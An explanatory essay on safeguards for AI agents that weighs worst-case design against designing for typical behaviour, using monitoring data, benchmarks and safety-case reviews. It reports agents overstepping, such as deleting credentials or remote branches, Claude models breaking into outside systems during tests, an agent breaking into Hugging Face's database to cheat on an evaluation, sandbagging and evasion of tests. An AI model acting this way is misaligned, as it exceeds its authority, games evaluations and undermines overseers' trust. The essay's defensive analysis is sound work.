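# Worst-case assumptions and typical behaviour in the design of safeguards for AI agents

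## What agents do, how safeguards slow them, and what "worst case" means

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It runs code, changes files, searches the web or sends messages, then looks at the result and picks its next step, whereas a chatbot returns text for someone to read. Each action is a tool call, in which the model writes a request, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to a computer's operating system) or a web request, and ordinary software carries it out. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes agents as systems that pursue loosely specified goals and work without continuous human intervention. That independence makes agents useful, but it also means they can finish a harmful action before anybody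 has seen it.

A safeguard is anything outside the model that prevents, checks or limits its actions. Designers decide how strict to make a safeguard based on what they assume about the model. Under a worst-case assumption, they treat the model as if it may be trying to cause harm, however unlikely that is. The alternative is to design for typical behaviour, which is what models do in the great majority of real uses and is mostly harmless. Safeguards built on the worst-case assumption are meant to protect people when it matters most, but they also slow every harmless action, and people often switch off safeguards that slow them too much.

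Four kinds of safeguard come up again and again:

- A permission prompt asks a person to approve one action before it runs.
- An automatic check, usually a second language model, approves or blocks the action in the person's place.
- A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and machines the agent can reach.
- Restricted access means giving the agent only the keys and rights its task needs, a principle that security engineers call least privilege.

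Products combine different kinds of safeguards. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the sandbox sets a technical boundary and a separate approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it, as OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains. *How we contain Claude across products*, from Claude's developer, Anthropic, makes a related distinction between supervising what an agent does and limiting what it is able to do. Limits have the advantage of working whether the problem comes from the user, the model or an attacker. For example, if a password never enters the sandbox, nothing inside can leak it.

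### One clean-up request under four safeguards

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 account of the automatic check in its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a case from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. A developer told the agent to "clean up old branches". In git, the system most programmers use to track versions of their code, a branch is a named line of work, stored locally on the developer's own machine or remotely on a server the whole team shares. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the ones that looked old, and issued a command to delete them. The developer may have meant only the local branches, or may have meant exactly what the agent did, and a safeguard has to cope with both possibilities.

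A permission prompt stops the agent before it runs the delete command and shows the command to the developer. A developer who reads the pattern, notices that it points at the server and knows what it will match can prevent the mistake. If the developer did want the deletion, the prompt adds a click and the time the agent sat idle, which is a few seconds if the developer is watching or an afternoon if they have gone into a meeting. Prompts for other commands add the same delay. In its manual mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, and people become less attentive as the requests pile up (approval fatigue).

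Anthropic's automatic check would block the deletion because the request was vague, the action is irreversible and the developer may have meant local branches. The agent is told why and can look for a safer route or ask the developer. If the developer did want the branches deleted, the documentation requires their approval to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. The approval then covers only that action. General permission to "delete branches" would probably not lift the block, but a list of branch names should.

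A sandbox restricts an agent without judging what the developer meant. The one in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) lets the agent write inside the current project folder and connect only to approved servers. If the team's git server is not approved, the delete command cannot reach it, and the developer is notified and can decide whether to allow the connection. Local branches are normally stored inside the project folder, where the agent can write, so the sandbox may not protect them. A developer who did want the remote branches deleted has to allow the connection or run the command by hand. The agent also cannot fetch colleagues' changes until someone adds the server to the approved list.

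Restricted access is a stricter safeguard. In the web version of Claude Code, the agent holds a limited git credential instead of the developer's real ones. The limited credential works only with a proxy, which inspects each git operation, checking for example that the agent pushes only to the branch set up for it, and then attaches the real credential. Git deletes a remote branch through a push, so a proxy like this should block the deletion even when no one is supervising the agent. The drawback is that a developer who wants a blocked operation can't get it by rewording the request, and has to do it by hand or give the agent broader permissions.

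Giving an agent broader permissions is a tempting way to avoid the delays that safeguards cause. The cyber agencies describe a scenario in which an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker who then compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all of that access and can approve payments without setting off an alert.

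Agents do overstep on requests like these. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 500 harmless tasks, each of which an agent can finish without exceeding its authority. One is a casual request to tidy a folder of five files, where two are rubbish and one is the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three of the four agent products tested deleted the credentials. Across the benchmark, the three products with permissive settings overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model inside it. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. These rates don't show how often agents overstep in everyday use, because the benchmark includes only scenarios in which a careless agent would overstep more than a cautious one. The comparison between products is more informative. The same model, Claude Sonnet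 4.6, overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another.

### Where dangerous actions come from

Anthropic's March account gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The branch deletion can illustrate all of them, because the command would be the same each time. An overeager agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but takes a step the user would not have approved. It recognises the branches as shared and deletes them anyway as clutter. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges how far the effects reach and takes a colleague's branches for its own. In prompt injection, someone has planted instructions in a file, web page or tool result, and the agent follows those instead of the user's. A misaligned model deletes the branches to serve some goal of its own.

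The company wrote of misaligned models, "We don't currently see this in practice", and said it evaluates every model it releases for the problem. It tuned its check to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, the two causes for which it had examples from internal testing. It noted that the defence is to block the action, whatever the cause.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, pursuing the task even when this could do harm. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. It thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to conduct an attack.

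Strictly, this does not overturn the March statement, which concerned models with goals of their own. But that definition of misalignment was narrow. A broader one, which counts a model as misaligned if it pursues aims or accepts harms that its developers and users would reject, also covers the reckless models. The broader definition is more useful for designing safeguards, because knowing that an agent was only trying to finish its exercise does little to help the owner of a system it has broken into.

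The list of four also omits users who direct the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. Anthropic's containment article, from May 2026, calls this user misuse and lists it alongside model misbehaviour and external attackers. A developer might order the deletion of a rival team's branches, or paste in a command without understanding it. A check that compares the agent's actions with the user's wishes offers little protection in such a case, but a credential that cannot delete branches still prevents their deletion.

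### Four things a worst case can be about

A "worst-case" safeguard can assume the worst about the model's aims, the inputs it receives, the environment it runs in, or the size of the harm. Designers rarely assume the worst about all four, so the term tells readers little unless they know which ones it covers. Two people who seem to disagree about worst-case design may be thinking of different ones.

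Safeguards designed for hostile inputs often assume that the agent itself has good aims. OpenAI's Auto-review, which automatically checks actions that would leave the Codex sandbox, is an example. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe testing it against injected instructions that try to steal secrets or run hostile code. They warn that it does not protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intent, and that this risk needs other monitoring. Academic designs tend to make the same assumption. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 systems that let users set an agent's permissions. Most of those that stated what they were guarding against expected the agent to go wrong through injected instructions or its own errors, and all but one of the 21 assumed that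 the agent and its provider were benign.

Other designs are pessimistic about an agent's aims but fairly relaxed about some of the harm it could do. Anthropic first built Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, to run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one, in case Claude at some point behaved in a misaligned way. The user's credentials stay outside, and the agent can see little beyond the folder the user has chosen, but a misbehaving agent can still do damage inside that folder. Accepting that risk seems reasonable if the folder holds draft slides with a backup elsewhere, and much less so if it holds the only copy of a firm's accounts.

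Assumptions about an agent's surroundings are easy to overlook because people take them for facts. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed, the models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards used in released versions, as is standard in such tests. This practice relies on isolation for safety, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. The branch example involves similar optimism on a smaller scale, since a developer may let the agent run freely on the assumption that the server keeps a backup or refuses to delete important branches.

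Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) rates the size of a harm on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file, a reversible change on one machine, scores 0. Deleting rows from a company's live database scores 7, and leaking its entire source code, which nobody can undo, scores 10. The branch deletion might belong near the bottom if colleagues hold copies, and much higher if the branches contained a month of work that exists nowhere else. Because the command looks the same in both cases, a designer who is pessimistic about harm assumes that every deletion destroys the only copy. Anthropic's check is more selective. It lets most file edits inside the project folder through unexamined, since the developer can review them afterwards in the version history.

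### Friction and error rates

Friction is the burden a safeguard imposes when the agent is behaving well. Its most visible form is interruption, which also causes delay. Automatic checks cause delay too, because each review adds a round trip to another model before the action runs. A safeguard can also block a legitimate action, which may force the agent to retry once or may halt a long job. Some safeguards take abilities away. In Anthropic's chat product, Claude runs code in a temporary container with no access to the user's own files, which keeps possible damage small but rules out many useful tasks. Safeguards can also cost money and staff time. On some accounts the automatic check's use of the model counts towards the customer's bill, and staff must reconfigure a sandbox whenever the agent needs something new.

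Safeguards often replace one form of friction with another. Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, but developers then had to decide which folders and servers the agent could reach. In an illustrative count from inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues report that 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted somebody under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused 7. After 4 of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped to ask the user, so by this measure interruptions fell from 720 to 3.

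The count does not show whether the check was right. Some of the 713 approved actions may have been dangerous, and some of the 7 refused ones harmless. Judging a check takes three more quantities. The base rate is the share of all actions that are dangerous. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the check blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. Here is how they fit together, with invented figures:

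| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions | 50 | 9,940 | 9,990 |
| Dangerous actions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| All actions | 58 | 9,942 | 10,000 |

The base rate is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. The false positive rate is 50 in 9,990, or about 0.5%, and the false negative rate is 2 in 10, or 20%. Despite the low false positive rate, 50 of the check's 58 blocks, or about 86%, are mistakes, because harmless actions are so much more common than dangerous ones. If dangerous actions were ten times rarer and the check's error rates stayed the same, the developer would see about 50 mistaken blocks for every dangerous action, and the check would still miss one dangerous action in five.

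The rates also depend on which actions the total includes. OpenAI's 7 refusals are about 1% of the actions that Auto-review examined, which describes the reviewer, and 0.07% of everything the agents did, which is closer to what a user would notice. None of these rates measures how bad a missed action is. The two dangerous actions that got through in the table count the same whether somebody loses an hour's work or a company loses its customer records.

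## The case for assuming the model may behave badly

People who defend the worst-case assumption can accept that today's agents are mostly harmless. They argue that nobody can yet tell a trustworthy model from an untrustworthy one that has behaved well so far, at least not with the confidence needed when the possible harm is serious, so a safeguard should work in either case. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) base their argument on the size of the harm. Their paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, is Google DeepMind's plan for AI that matches highly skilled people at a wide range of mental work. They argue that for most risks, a developer can release a technology in stages, watch what goes wrong and fix it. This approach fails for an incident large enough to damage humanity significantly, because waiting for the first one would be too dangerous. They concede that early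 precautions rest on limited evidence, which makes them more likely to be unnecessary or to backfire.

### Six reasons to plan for the worst

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguished six reasons for assuming the worst, after noticing that he had been confusing two of them. Mary Phuong suggested to him that the subject could be divided into two questions, when people should believe that things will go badly and when they should concentrate on the cases where things go badly, however likely those are. So a designer can plan for a hostile model while believing that hostile models are rare.

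One reason for a pessimistic belief is that something may be searching for whatever the designer's safeguards fail to stop. Shlegeris expects that if ten clever people inspect a misaligned AI's plans for hidden traps, the AI will find a trap that they miss. The rarity of harmful plans among all possible plans does not protect against such a search. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a numerical example. A program takes inputs of one kilobyte, of which there are about 10²⁴⁰⁰, and misbehaves on only 10¹⁰⁰ of them. Random testing at a billion inputs a second would not find a bad input before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program may still find one. This supports a pessimistic belief about what happens if there is an opponent, but it is not evidence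 that there is one.

Things can also go badly without an opponent, if most of the possible outcomes are bad. Training adjusts a model step by step until it scores well, and many different models might score equally well. If most of them have bad aims, training will probably produce one of those, even though nothing steers it that way. Shlegeris's example is an argument by Hubinger and colleagues that training has more paths to a deceptive model than to a reliably well-meaning one. If half the models that training could find were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be half, so an objection to the pessimistic version would have to dispute the proportions.

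Shlegeris credits Ryan Greenblatt with another reason, the planning fallacy, which is people's tendency to be too optimistic about their plans. It also supports a pessimistic belief, though only weakly, because designers can infer from it which way to shift their estimates but not how far.

The other three reasons mainly support a pessimistic design. The most important of them for safeguards is generality, a reason Shlegeris borrows from cryptographers. A solution that works under harsh assumptions also works under mild ones, but the reverse is often false.

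Researchers can choose which scenarios to work on by asking where their work would make the most difference. Suppose the chance of success rises along a logistic (S-shaped) curve as safety work catches up with the difficulty of the problem. The slope of that curve at a success probability p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. The same work therefore raises the chance of success about 25 times as much at 50% as at either extreme. Researchers who expect things to go well should work on worse scenarios than they expect, and those who expect disaster should work on better ones. Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, applies this to a careless project whose odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might multiply its chances by five, but the odds against it would still be 200,000 to 1. The argument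 suits a researcher picking a project better than a company protecting its customers, since the company has to protect them in the likely scenarios as well.

Finally, safety may depend on avoiding many failures that are each unlikely. Shlegeris does not think that a terrorist will join the team that labels an AI's training data and poison it, but he guesses that there are 100 other scenarios about as plausible. If each had a 1% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 63%. This reason doesn't fit neatly on either side of Phuong's division, because a designer can consider each scenario unlikely and still have to believe that at least one will probably happen.

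Computer security has a tradition of taking such small failures seriously. Yudkowsky quotes an example from Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*. Companies used to send email from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, assuming that replies would go nowhere. Someone registered the domain and began receiving them, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

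### The cryptographer's argument

When cryptographers invented public-key encryption, they asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message between them. Shlegeris imagines somebody objecting that this is unrealistically pessimistic, since usually nobody is listening. The cryptographer can agree and still keep the assumption, because a method that keeps messages private when an eavesdropper reads all of them also works when eavesdroppers read only a few or none. If no such method exists, the cryptographer has learned that people need some other way to keep eavesdroppers out.

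This approach to design goes back at least to 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The best known, as translated in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. Only the key has to stay secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas points out elsewhere that the principle does not require designers to publish the method, only to design it as if it were public. An army could design on this assumption without believing that the enemy had a copy of the system.

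Kerckhoffs's last principle gets less attention. In the same list in which he assumed that the enemy had stolen the machine, he also required that the system be easy to use, without mental strain or knowledge of a long list of rules.

The modern name for this attitude is the security mindset. Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, describes it as thinking about how things can be made to fail, whereas engineers usually think about how to make them work. As an example, he recalls an ant farm that came with a card for ordering the ants by post. His friend was surprised that ants came by post, but Schneier noticed that the company would send live ants to anyone whose address he wrote on the card.

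Yudkowsky thinks that imagining attacks and blocking them, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is the easier half of the skill. The harder half is removing assumptions. An ordinary paranoid who worries about a file of passwords hides it in a protected part of the disk, or encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere. Someone with the full security mindset designs the system so that the computer never stores the passwords, only a one-way hash of each. A hash is a scrambled version that can confirm a password but cannot easily be turned back into one, so the system stays fairly safe even if a thief reads the file. A later post, *Security mindset*, describes the goal as a positive argument for security that rests on few assumptions, each of them very certain. The number of assumptions matters because ten independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be true, have only about a 60% chance of all being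 true.

Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to AI when someone told him that an AI system was unlikely to gain power quickly while running overnight. He replied that the designer should not have to guess the speed, because the code should never hurt anyone "regardless of the true value of that background parameter". He would have the system stop after a fixed amount of improvement and wait for a person to approve what had happened. Designers can treat a model's aims as another background parameter. For example, the limited git credential in Claude Code's web version works whatever those aims are.

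The analogy with encryption is weaker when it comes to inconvenience. Encrypting a message hardly inconveniences the sender when nobody is listening, but a safeguard that stops an agent every few minutes inconveniences the user considerably when the agent is harmless. By the cryptographer's argument, the protection carries over to easier cases, but it may not be worth the inconvenience there.

Yudkowsky's security expert estimates that building a novel system robustly takes at least two more years or 50% more development time, whichever is less, and calls even that very optimistic. She adds that OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, can't do a tenth of what the more popular Ubuntu does. For software that destroys nothing important when it fails, she recommends fixing bugs as they appear. So even Yudkowsky reserves full worst-case design for systems that can do serious damage.

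### The minimax rule

Decision theorists have a formal rule for this kind of caution. Let S be the set of available safeguards and M the set of models that the designer considers possible. Let L(s, m) be the total loss when safeguard s is in place and the model turns out to be m, counting friction as well as harm. The minimax rule picks the safeguard whose greatest loss is smallest:

s* = arg min over s in S of [ max over m in M of L(s, m) ]

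Here is an example with invented losses:

| | Well-behaved model | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Light checks | 1 | 1,000 |
| Strict checks | 20 | 50 |

If the designer considers both models, the greatest loss is 1,000 under light checks and 50 under strict checks, so the rule leads to strict checks. If the designer considers only the well-behaved model, the loss is 1 under light checks and 20 under strict checks, so the rule leads to light checks. Both cases use the same table and differ only in which models the designer considers.

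The minimax rule does not use probabilities. It recommends strict checks whether the chance of a misaligned model is one in two or one in a billion, provided that the designer counts such a model as possible. An expected-loss rule would weight each loss by its probability and could give different answers in those two cases. Defenders of minimax see leaving out probability as a strength when nobody can estimate it. The drawback is that the decision about which models to count as possible has to take the place of an estimate.

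The table also makes the cryptographer's argument precise. The loss from strict checks is at most 50 with either model, so the average loss cannot exceed 50 under any mixture of the two. Even with that guarantee, strict checks can be a poor choice, because if the model is well behaved, the loss from them is 20 times the loss from light checks.

### Whether there is an opponent

Shlegeris wrote his post because researchers sometimes reason that if a dangerous model could get through training undetected, they should assume that one will. This wrongly treats training as an opponent that searches for models that will hurt people. How common dangerous models are among those training might produce matters much more than whether one exists somewhere in the space of possible models.

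A deployed model with bad aims may look for gaps in its safeguards. Suppose one training run in a thousand would produce a dangerous model that passes every test. A technique that halves that frequency halves the risk. Now suppose such a model is running inside a company whose safeguards have ten gaps. Closing five may achieve little, since the model needs only one. A developer can therefore reason about frequencies when deciding how to train a model and assume the worst when designing the safeguards around it. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* draws a related contrast with computer security, where attackers are a given, whereas AI developers have some say in whether their system becomes an adversary.

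When a model makes an honest mistake, nobody is looking for weaknesses in the safeguards, and Shah and colleagues conclude that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and releasing in stages, should deal with AI mistakes about as well as it deals with human ones. In prompt injection, however, a human attacker does look for those weaknesses, even if the model means well.

Overeager agents have no wish to defeat a safeguard, but an agent that tries another route each time something blocks it may still find a gap. In his dialogue, Yudkowsky says that the optimisation matters more than the adversary. A system is hard to protect when a steady force selects for particular outcomes, and determination to finish a task can be such a force. The Claude models that broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026 were pursuing the exercise they had been given. So the case for worst-case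 safeguards does not depend entirely on models having secret goals, although a merely persistent agent will probably search less cleverly than one that is trying to get out.

### Assuming bad aims and measuring abilities

If a designer allows for every conceivable model, the minimax rule doesn't help in choosing between safeguards, and its only consistent advice is to do without the agent. If the table included a third model, one so capable that it gets past every check, that model would cause a loss of about 1,000 under light checks and about 1,020 under strict ones, because strict checks add friction without stopping it. The rule would then go back to recommending light checks. If the designer could also leave the agent switched off, losing 200 in work, the rule would recommend that instead.

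Worst-case designers reply that they can assume bad aims while measuring abilities. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how to do this. The designer assumes that some models and users will pursue their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe. A red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, then lists those strategies and tries to determine whether models and users could carry them out despite the safeguards. AI control, a research programme, builds oversight on the same assumption.

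Shah and colleagues say that Google DeepMind's approach does not need to withstand arbitrarily capable AI. They expect general abilities to grow without large sudden jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually, so they prepare for the abilities that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale. This makes the problem manageable, but the safeguards then depend on the forecast being accurate. If abilities did jump, a model could exceed the range the safeguards were built for before anyone had measured its abilities.

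Tests of dangerous abilities can be misleading because a model with bad aims has a reason to do badly on them deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. One countermeasure is to train the model on examples of the task done well to see whether a hidden ability appears. Shah and colleagues describe an experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues taught a capable model to imitate a weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. Training on expert demonstrations often brought the ability back without the password. This result is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, and a model that hid its abilities for its own reasons might resist the training more effectively.

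Clymer and colleagues also recommend a margin of safety. If a model cannot do even an easier version of a dangerous task, a modest measurement error matters less. The margin shrinks as models improve, so designers who rely on it have to keep measuring it.

### Two developers' versions

Google DeepMind describes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is training the model to pursue the intended goals. The second assumes that this training has failed. It treats the model much like an untrusted insider, an employee who might misuse their access, and relies on measures such as monitoring, logging and limits on access. Shah and colleagues note that AI systems will probably do more specialised jobs than human staff, so a company can restrict each one more tightly.

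DeepMind still assumes that its models may behave badly. In June, Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) reported on a 35-page plan in which the company treats agents as potential rogue insiders and acknowledges that the alignment problem may never be fully solved. Rohin Shah, who leads the company's work on the subject, described the question behind the plan to the magazine: "If the first line of defense—alignment—fails, how can we mitigate harm anyway?"

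Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) is more optimistic. It proposes that the developer audit a trained model with many methods at once, including behavioural tests and inspection of its internal workings. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, rewinds the training and tries again. The developer also keeps monitoring the model after release. According to the essay, existing training methods will probably be able to align early human-level systems, at least under good conditions, and known techniques will probably catch a dangerous failure before it does irreversible harm.

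The essay contrasts the bumpers plan with control research, which aims to build safeguards that work even if the model is arbitrarily misaligned. Under the bumpers plan, developers gather evidence about how well aligned the model is and use it to build safeguards more selectively. They assume that any one attempt at alignment might fail, but they do not prepare for the worst form of every failure.

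The plan depends on the checks failing independently. Six checks that each miss 30% of dangerous models would together miss about 7 in 10,000 if their failures were unrelated, but 30% if they all missed the same models. Yudkowsky distrusts such layering. The security expert in his dialogue argues that a lock with seven hidden keys is little better than a lock with two, because a thief who can find the first two can probably find the rest. She accepts extra layers as a fallback but wants one main defence that is supposed to hold on its own. Anthropic acknowledges in its essay that its plan largely gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety because they are unlikely to be ready in time.

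The essay also acknowledges that repeated retraining adds another risk, because a developer who retrains until a model passes the tests is selecting for any model that passes, including one that evades them. The size of this risk depends on how often training produces a good model. If each attempt has a 90% chance of producing a good model, a 9% chance of producing a bad model that the tests catch, and a 1% chance of producing a bad model that they miss, retraining until something passes leaves about a 1% chance of ending up with a bad model. If only 1% of attempts produced a good model and the tests still missed 1%, the chance would be 50%. Enough repetition can make the whole procedure act somewhat like an adversary in Shlegeris's sense, although training itself is not one.

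### Arguing that a model cannot, or that it would not

The worst-case assumption also affects how a developer can argue that a system is safe. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. Six British industries already used safety cases when Clymer and colleagues proposed them for advanced AI. *Safety Cases* illustrates the main arguments with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control), or does not steal (trustworthiness). For much more advanced systems, a developer could also defer to a credible AI adviser.

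To argue that a model is unable to cause a harm, a developer lists the ways in which an unrestricted model could cause it and designs harmless stand-in tasks that require the same abilities. The developer then trains the model on those tasks and shows that it still fails. This argument does not depend on the model's goals. To argue that the model is trustworthy, the developer has to show that it behaves as intended across a wide range of situations and will continue to do so in use, where conditions differ from the tests. A developer who assumes that the model may be hostile cannot use the trustworthiness argument.

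The natural argument for the safety of earlier models was that they could not cause severe harm. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that this inability was probably the cleanest reason to think that the models of the time would not cause a catastrophe. DeepMind made a detailed case of this kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an adequate understanding of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that tests showed Gemini lacked the necessary abilities.

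*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports on a three-month review by six outside reviewers. They praise the safety case for avoiding the harder problem of proving alignment, but they doubt its premise that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither failure involved stealth. Knight's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the losses from the CrowdStrike failure are well above it, and that one counterexample is enough to weaken the premise. It also counts against DeepMind's decision to leave mistakes out of its plan because they are much less likely than misuse or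 misalignment to cause severe harm.

The reviewers' other main worry is that inability arguments will stop holding as models become more capable. Understanding its own situation and having some of the skills that underlie stealth make a model more useful, so developers are working to add the abilities that these arguments assume are missing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would eventually have to move to arguments based on control or trustworthiness, for which established methods did not yet exist. Those methods are still weak. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026), which proposes a standard for AI in healthcare, calls trustworthiness the argument that the field is currently least equipped to make. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases for borrowing the name from safety-critical industries while departing from their practice, in particular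 by paying too little attention to hazards over a system's whole life.

If designers can no longer assume that an agent is unable to cause harm, and cannot show that it is trustworthy, they have to rely on control, which means restricting what the agent can do. A designer who keeps to the worst-case assumption therefore has to tighten those restrictions as agents become more capable, even though that is when users would gain the most from letting them work without interference.

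## The case for designing around how models usually behave

Other designers think that tightening restrictions as agents improve wastes much of what the agents can do. They would set safeguards according to how agents behave in ordinary use and how serious their mistakes are. They can accept that agents sometimes cause harm, but unlike worst-case designers, they consider how likely each harm is, which the minimax rule leaves out. The rarer a harm is, the less friction they would accept to prevent it.

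### What a prompt costs and what it is worth

A simple rule captures this view. Let p be the chance that an action causes a certain harm, L the size of that harm, r the share of such harms that a safeguard prevents, and c the cost of the safeguard per action. The safeguard is worth its friction when

p × L × r > c

Suppose one action in a million would destroy a database worth $1 million, and a permission prompt takes ten seconds of a developer's time, at $60 an hour. Each prompt costs about $0.17. If the developer always catches the bad action, each prompt prevents an expected loss of $1, six times its cost. Under the rule, the agent should therefore ask every time, even though the harm is very rare, so the rule does not automatically favour light safeguards.

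The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If p were one in ten million, the prompt would be worth $0.10 and would no longer pay for itself. It would also stop paying for itself if the developer caught less than about 17% of the bad actions. When Anthropic showed one clearly dangerous command to each of 1,053 paid testers, 13.6% of the testers stopped it. At that rate, the prompt would be worth about $0.14.

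Automatic checks can be much cheaper. *StepGuard* (2026), which presents a model that inspects an agent's tool calls, reports a delay of 0.6 seconds per call. If somebody is waiting, that delay costs one cent at the same wage, so the check would pay for itself by preventing 1% of the harm. A full calculation would also include the cost of blocking harmless actions.

The rule adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. Suppose that nine-tenths of the million-dollar loss falls on customers whose records were in the database. The developer's own share of the expected loss is $0.10 per action, so a selfish developer would switch off a prompt worth $1 to everyone combined. People's willingness to switch off a safeguard is therefore weak evidence that it isn't worth having. The loss can also fall on another company. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026)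 mentions an internal OpenAI agent that broke into the production database of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Tighter safeguards would have slowed OpenAI down, but Hugging Face suffered the break-in.

### What is at stake in an ordinary action

Much of the evidence that L is usually small comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. Claude read each call in context and scored its risk from 1 (no consequences if something went wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm), as well as how independently the agent was acting. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores in each group.

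Most of the calls were low-risk. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The average risk was 1.7 for sending meeting reminders and 4.4 for displaying medical records to users who asked for them. The riskiest group Anthropic lists, at 6.0, was disguised code for stealing access keys, and the company suspects that many such calls were security tests. If the labels are roughly right, a prompt before every action would interrupt somebody about 125 times for each irreversible action.

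The risk scores measure what would happen if an action went wrong, so a designer can use them to estimate L but can learn very little about p from them. They are also an imperfect measure of L, because Claude produced the labels and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Where the researchers could check the labels, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% figure for human involvement is an upper bound.

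The researchers also saw each call on its own. Reading a customer file and posting text to a website may each look harmless, even if the posted text is the customer file. Other calls may be safer than they look, because an Anthropic customer's staff may review the result later without Anthropic seeing the review.

The sample covers one provider, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of it. The published groups leave out tasks that only a few customers perform, which are a likely source of unusual harms. The 0.8% of sampled actions that were irreversible still amounts to about 8,000 actions. Anthropic warns that reassuring averages can hide riskier uses, which it expects to become more common.

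L must be the average loss, which is also hard to estimate when a few accidents are far worse than the rest. Suppose that 99 accidents in 100 cost $1,000 and the other costs $100 million. The average is about $1 million, but a designer who studied 50 accidents would have a 60% chance of seeing only $1,000 accidents, and would then estimate L at a thousandth of its true value. If the worst losses have no clear upper limit, even a large collection of past accidents may not give a stable average.

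### How often agents misbehave

Designers can get evidence about p from what developers find when they monitor their own agents. In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors its staff's coding agents. These agents are a demanding case because they can reach some company systems and read the code behind some of the safeguards. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), a monitor built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers. Because the monitor runs after the session, it doesn't delay the agent's work, but it also can't prevent the agent's actions.

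OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of agent runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the agents. If there were 20 million runs, that is one moderate alert per 20,000 runs. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. OpenAI found agents that were too willing to work around restrictions to finish a task, but no sign of motives beyond the task.

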